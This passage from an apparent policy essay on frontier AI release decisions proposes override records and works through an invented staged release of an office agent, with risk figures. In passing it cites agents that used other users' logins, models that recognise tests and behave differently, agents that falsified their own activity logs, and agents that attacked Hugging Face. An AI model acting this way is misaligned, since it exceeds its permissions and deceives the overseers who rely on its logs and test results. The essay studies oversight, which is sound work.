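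The critics' case for access to Slack messages is less clear than their case for interviews. Private messages would probably reveal more about a disputed release than any official report. But employees who knew that outsiders were reading might move their arguments to phone calls, which would leave no written record. Interviewing an engineer who wants to talk doesn't carry that risk, so OpenAI's insistence on being present at the start is harder to justify.

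None of the four has a vote on whether OpenAI releases a model, but they can still influence the company through what they publish. A report that appears after a release can affect only later releases. A METR report that month on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation.

### Who should hold the decision

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that the decision should not have been OpenAI's. Each company gains from having the best model on the market, and a competitor can profit from another's caution. Google, Meta and other companies trying to catch up have even more reason to ignore a warning. He wants governments to be able to test each model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

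OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. In late November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI's pause in training in September had cost it commercially.

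That example is the best argument for a common rule. An executive whose testers advise her to wait currently has to weigh the danger against the business she would lose to companies that don't wait. If every company had to stop at the same threshold, she would lose less business by waiting and have less reason to override her staff.

OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.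 If only OpenAI can measure a threshold, it would be free to make both the estimate and the decision.

A government agency would know less about a model than the people who built it and would depend on the company to tell it what the testers had found. Like a safety chief with a veto, it might refuse too much. It would not end overrides either, since FDA managers approved eteplirsen and Elevidys over their reviewers' objections. But the FDA published the memos on eteplirsen, including those in which staff argued against approval, and no AI developer has to publish such memos.

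## A worked override record for an AI release

An AI developer can start recording its staff's objections without a law requiring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their October 2026 proposal so that one laboratory can begin without waiting for the others. Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor working inside the company would read the full record. The public would learn who was responsible for the decision and whether anyone had objected, but not the objectors' names, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it.

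The company would also publish counts of the decisions it recorded, challenged, changed and stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number changed after a challenge is the most informative about control. Many stops could mean alert supervisors or poor checks earlier on. But an executive could inflate the number of changed decisions by asking for a full release when she wants only a partial one, then backing down when challenged.

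They expect companies to game the figures and foresee other failures. A company might log staff objections after the decision, when they can no longer change it, and still appear to have considered them. It might publish fluent answers that nobody can check. Investors might then take publication as a sign that someone has dealt with the danger.

A complete record also means little if the person who signs it doesn't understand it, which is more likely now that an AI system can draft a persuasive safety argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that staff set out the safety argument, its evidence and its simplifications in an "Understanding Basis". The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement" saying that she understands enough of it to make this decision. To support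 that claim, she must show that she can reason through the argument, explain it, predict how it would change in other circumstances, challenge it and revise it. One suggested test is to defend the case without AI help. She also lists what she does not understand and states whether her decision depends on it.

A team of four spent 12 weeks trying this out on an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They started with a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for internal use. It did not fit because it covered only severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker's limit was $10 million. The team could not justify the use they had first planned, so they changed the decision to one about investing in more controls and evidence, which was a sensible result. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not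 give them to anyone, so nobody yet knows whether people who pass them make better decisions.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are more doubtful about written justifications, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety. They also find no agreed way to present an estimate so that an executive can use it while still seeing how uncertain it is, or to combine separate dangers into one judgement. A company that accepts a 2% chance of each of ten unrelated disasters has accepted about an 18% chance of at least one.

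### Releasing to a tenth of the volume

In this invented case, a company has built an AI agent that does office work on its customers' computers. Safety staff estimate an 8% chance that, over 90 days of full release, the agent will take a serious unauthorised action, such as changing a customer's systems with a login nobody gave it. The company's limit is 2%, so the staff recommend against the release. The executive in charge instead proposes a staged release at a tenth of the planned volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release among the ways a developer can reduce risk.

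Whether it reduces this risk enough depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose full release means 10 million tasks in 90 days, and each task has the same small, independent chance *p* of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident in *n* tasks is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this formula, in which each request has its own probability. If the chance for the full release is 8%, *p* is about 1 in 120 million. With a tenth of the tasks, the chance is 1 − 0.92^0.1, or about 0.8%. The executive concludes that her plan is well within the limit.

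The staff reply that about half of the risk comes from one suspected flaw. When a login expired during a task, the company's previous model sometimes searched for another user's login. Staff retrained the new model and think this probably fixed the flaw, but they are not sure. Logins expire in about 2% of tasks, so the agent would encounter about 20,000 expired logins even at a tenth of the volume. If the flaw remains, it will almost certainly cause an incident at either volume.

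| Where the risk comes from | Full release | A tenth of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks only | 8% | 0.8% |
| Half from the flaw, half from separate tasks | 8% | 4.5% |
| – the flaw | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| – separate tasks | 4.1% | 0.4% |

(Two risks of 4.1% combine to 8%, not 8.2%, because both could happen.)

Cutting the volume reduces the number of chances for a random accident, but it doesn't change whether the model has a flaw before customers start using it.

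Experiments with AI agents give the staff some support. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with 14.6% if their failures had been independent. In *agent-risk* (2026), two agents worked in relay, and both broke the rules in 8.5% of 1,600 runs, compared with about 2% if their violations had been independent. These agents shared a mission, so one hard task or bad handover could make both fail, and unrelated customers' tasks would probably have less in common. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that even programs that coding agents had written separately did not fail independently. These results suggest that the executive should have to argue for independence rather than assume it, though they don't show that half is the right share for the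 flaw.

Barrett and colleagues call this kind of simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is true enough for the decision and helps people understand it. They would test whether the executive understands the 0.8% figure she is relying on by asking her to predict how it would change if half the risk came from the flaw.

### A test for the flaw

The staff could begin by sorting the agent's failures in earlier tests by cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this automatically, based on what triggered each failure and what would have corrected it. Independence looks more plausible if every failure has a different cause, but if half of them began with an expired login, the staff are probably right.

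They could then test for the flaw directly. They would copy 5,000 real tasks that customers gave the previous model into a sealed environment, make the login expire partway through each task, and leave another user's login within reach. If a surviving flaw would show in at least one such task in 1,000, as they think, they would expect at least five failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%.

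A smaller test would not be enough. A test of 500 tasks would have about a 61% chance of missing a flaw that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, but that flaw would occur about 20 times among the 20,000 expired logins in the limited release. The staff should also vary the wording of the tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewriting a harmful request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

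A single failure would end the proposal, but a clean result is harder to interpret because the model might recognise the test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked one of OpenAI's models to tell tests from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

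Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore built their tests from real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. The new model labelled these as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The team used the replies to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the real rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but one was 21 times too low. The method also misses very rare failures, since something that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. This makes it much better suited to finding a habit like the one with the logins than an accident with odds of 1 in 120 million.

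Suppose the company's test takes nine days and the agent passes all 5,000 tasks. An agent with the flaw would almost certainly fail at least one task unless it recognised the test, so the clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by roughly the chance that a flawed agent would recognise the test. The staff put that chance at 50%, which lowers the chance of a flaw from 4.1% to 2.1%. With the 0.4% from separate tasks, the total is 2.5%, still above the limit. The executive puts the chance of recognition at 20%, which lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.9% and the total to 1.3%.

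They began with figures of 4.5% and 0.8% and now disagree only about whether the agent would have recognised the test. Any figure below about 38% would keep the release within the limit, so the executive doesn't have to prove that her 20% is right.

### The completed record

She decides to go ahead. The record uses the fields from the water pump example, plus a field from Barrett and colleagues for what she doesn't understand.

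| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Staff estimate | 8% for 90 days of full release; 2.5% for this plan after the login test. The limit is 2% |
| Part rejected | The staff's 50% chance that a flawed agent would have recognised the test |
| Kind of override | On the facts. I put that chance at 20%, so the total is 1.3%. I have no authority to exceed the limit |
| Reasons and evidence | All 5,000 tasks came from real use. A separate copy of the model labelled 7% of them as tests, and 5% of unaltered tasks |
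| Staff's reply | The copy was looking for tests, while an agent at work may notice different clues. The spare logins were also easier to find than in a real office. We could accept 40%, which gives 2.1% |
| Alternatives | Another month of tests with better-hidden logins; an agent that stops whenever a login expires, which customers in our trials refused to use |
| Conditions | At most one million tasks; customers drawn by lot from those who apply; a separate program, not the agent, keeps the activity log |
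| What I don't understand | How the copy of the model tells tests from real tasks. My decision depends on it, and I rely on the evaluation team's check of 400 tasks with known answers |
| Stop rule | One confirmed unauthorised action; two blocked attempts with the same cause; or five blocked attempts in a week |
| Expiry | 31 May. Access ends automatically unless someone signs a new record |
| Owner | Her name, as head of products, under the release policy that the board approved |
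| Time of signing | 1 March, 11 am. The release begins on 2 March |

A board member who read this record could reasonably side with the staff, since the staff's lowest figure is 2.1% and another month of tests might resolve the disagreement. But the board member would know exactly what to ask about, and would not have to weigh an 8% estimate against an executive's general confidence in the product.

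The margin is also small. If the staff's figure for separate tasks is five times too low, an error within the usual range of Williams and colleagues' forecasts, the risk would be about 2.1%, above the 2% limit, even if the agent had no flaw. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often fail to include a safety margin when they apply their thresholds. A company that wanted to stay below 2% despite a fivefold underestimate might require an estimate below 0.4%, which this release would not meet.

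The executive could instead have accepted the staff's 2.5% estimate and argued that the agent's benefits justified exceeding the company's limit, but she would have had to take that decision to the board. An executive in her position may be tempted to talk herself into a lower forecast to avoid that meeting, so a reviewer should ask whether she held the 20% estimate before she knew she needed a figure below 38%.

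The activity log is separate because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the agents in the July incident at OpenAI falsified their own logs. Drawing customers by lot matters because a company that chose its most careful customers would probably see fewer incidents but learn less about how the agent behaves with everyone else. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that closer human oversight in a pilot may likewise hide problems that appear once oversight is reduced.

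The stop rule has to allow for false alarms. Suppose staff expect the safeguards to block about one attempt a week for unrelated reasons. Stopping at three blocked attempts in a week would halt the release in about 8% of weeks, or roughly once in 90 days, even if nothing unusual was wrong. Stopping at five would carry about a 5% chance of a false alarm over those 90 days. Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking the executive, but the executive should need a new record to restart it.

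### What 90 quiet days would justify

Suppose the release ends on 31 May without an incident. The agent has encountered about 20,000 expired logins, so the flaw is almost certainly gone. But the lack of incidents is very weak evidence about accidents in separate tasks, because even if the staff were exactly right about those, the limited release had a 99.6% chance of avoiding one. The next 90 days at full volume would still have about a 4.1% chance of an incident, twice the limit. On these figures, the company could increase the volume to a little under half of full release.

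The permission therefore needs an expiry date. Otherwise the executive could treat 90 days without incident as proof of safety and expand the release to everyone, even though the evidence supports only a much smaller step. The estimate for full release might also be too low. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that new kinds of failure can appear as the number of decisions grows.

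Jones and colleagues get more from a small test by estimating how likely each request is to produce a failure, instead of only counting failures. They then use the most dangerous requests in the test to predict how dangerous the worst one will be in a much larger release. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast could reveal a large danger the company had missed, but it is far too rough to distinguish 1.3% from 2.5%.

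### Which decisions need a record

A company that recorded only the final release would miss the earlier decisions that shape it, and one that demanded a full record for everything would get stock answers, as hospitals do. A reasonable rule would require a full record when someone in charge:

- releases a model, or expands its use, against a staff estimate or recommendation
- uses a model inside the company before staff have cleared it
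- cancels or shortens a safety test that staff asked for
- classes an incident as minor over the objection of the person who reported it
- gives an agent permissions that staff think are too broad.

One line would do for smaller departures from advice, and for decisions more cautious than the staff's.

Internal use belongs on the list because companies often use their most advanced models themselves before releasing them. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect many companies have no formal process for internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a record that covered only public releases would have left out the decisions behind that test.

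Permissions need their own record because an agent can keep using them after people have forgotten why it has them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. In the invented case, the company would list the office agent in the register and withdraw its access on 31 May unless somebody renewed it.

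Some decisions can't wait for a full record. Suppose attackers are exploiting a weakness in a model that customers already use. A patch is ready, but staff think it has a 3% chance of weakening another safeguard, and testing it would take a week. The executive could write down that estimate, why waiting is worse and when permission to use the patch ends, and have a second executive sign the note. After 72 hours, the company would have to withdraw the patch or complete the full record. Nobody should have to write a record before switching off a dangerous model.

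A competitor's launch should not count as an emergency. The company may lose customers by waiting, but that is a commercial cost, and the executive can give it as a reason for the override in an ordinary record. If she could use the short form whenever a rival released something, she would hardly ever have to write an ordinary record.

### Who sees what

Parts of a record could help an attacker. For example, someone who knew that an expired login might make the agent search for another one could try to trigger that search. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let companies withhold such details only for a stated reason and period, and would not let them hide the fact that a record exists. The executive can put the exact trigger in a restricted annex and keep the estimates, her reasons and the stop rule in the main document.

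| | Regulator or outside supervisor | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, limit and expiry date | Everything | Everything | Everything, on the day of release |
| Both estimates | Everything | Everything | The figures and a short reason for the difference |
| Staff's reply | Everything, with names | Everything, with names only if the objectors agree | A summary that the objectors have approved |
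| Details that could help an attacker | Everything | Only those who need them for their work | Nothing until the stated period ends |
| What happened | Serious incidents at once | Within a week | A short account after the expiry date |

This would give the public more than Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, since their summary omits the estimates. An attacker could learn almost nothing from the figures 2.5% and 1.3%, and without them readers cannot tell a narrow disagreement from a reckless one. But publishing the staff's figure also gives the company a reason to press them for a lower one, so it is even more important that the staff lock their estimate before the executive sees it and that the outside supervisor holds a copy.

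Staff need to see the main record because they are the most likely to notice if an executive has misreported their views. For the same reason, the objectors should approve the public summary of their reply. Otherwise the company could summarize "we think this exceeds the limit" as "staff raised some questions".

In the European Union, the AI Office is the natural recipient of the full record. Elsewhere, a company could give it to an independent board member or to outside evaluators it has invited in, provided they are free to read the annex and report that an override took place. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay outside supervisors from a fund shared by all the laboratories, so that no company could end the supervisors' work by refusing to pay them.

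### Delay and lawsuits

Executives may object that all this would slow them down. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that surgeons, pilots and auditors sign for their decisions without being slowed down. They offer no measurements to support this, and they disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of review. Their better argument is that a hospital or bank has to answer for what it does with an AI system, so it may buy sooner from a company that can show who checked the system and who approved it. But they concede that this depends on customers asking. If customers don't, the first company to keep records will do the extra work and get nothing in return.

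In the invented case, the executive could write her record in an afternoon, but the test took nine days. Suppose each day of delay cost $1 million and a serious incident would cost $500 million. On the staff's figures, the test had about a 2% chance of finding the flaw and preventing an incident, which made it worth about $10 million. On the executive's figures, the chance was about 3.2%, which made it worth about $16 million. The test was therefore worth its $9 million cost on either estimate. If each day of delay had cost $2 million, the test would have cost $18 million, more than either estimate of its value. The executive could then have used the same arithmetic to justify going ahead without it, but only with the board's permission to exceed the limit.

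The fuller procedure that Barrett and colleagues propose would delay the release longer. Their team spent 12 weeks on one imaginary company and still did not finish the analysis. That may be reasonable for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it is too much for a routine update. For most releases, a colleague could get some of the benefit by spending half an hour asking the executive to explain her numbers and predict what would change them.

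The legal objection to keeping a record is stronger. If the agent does break into a customer's systems, the customer's lawyers will want to show a court that staff put the risk above the limit and the executive went ahead anyway. She might have been safer without a written record. But the disagreement could still come out, without her reasons, through the company's test results, its emails or the staff who made the estimate. Her record would at least show that she had waited for a test, answered the staff and set a stop rule. It would help her much less if she had ignored the staff.

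Fear of lawsuits can also make executives too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. An executive can likewise avoid ever having to defend an override by always accepting her staff's estimates, even when they are badly wrong.

Lawmakers could reduce this legal risk. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using an override record as evidence of fault if the owner completed it before acting and did not mislead anyone. People the agent had harmed would then lose some of their best evidence. A fairer version would protect only the record and still allow the test results, the staff's estimate and their testimony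 as evidence.
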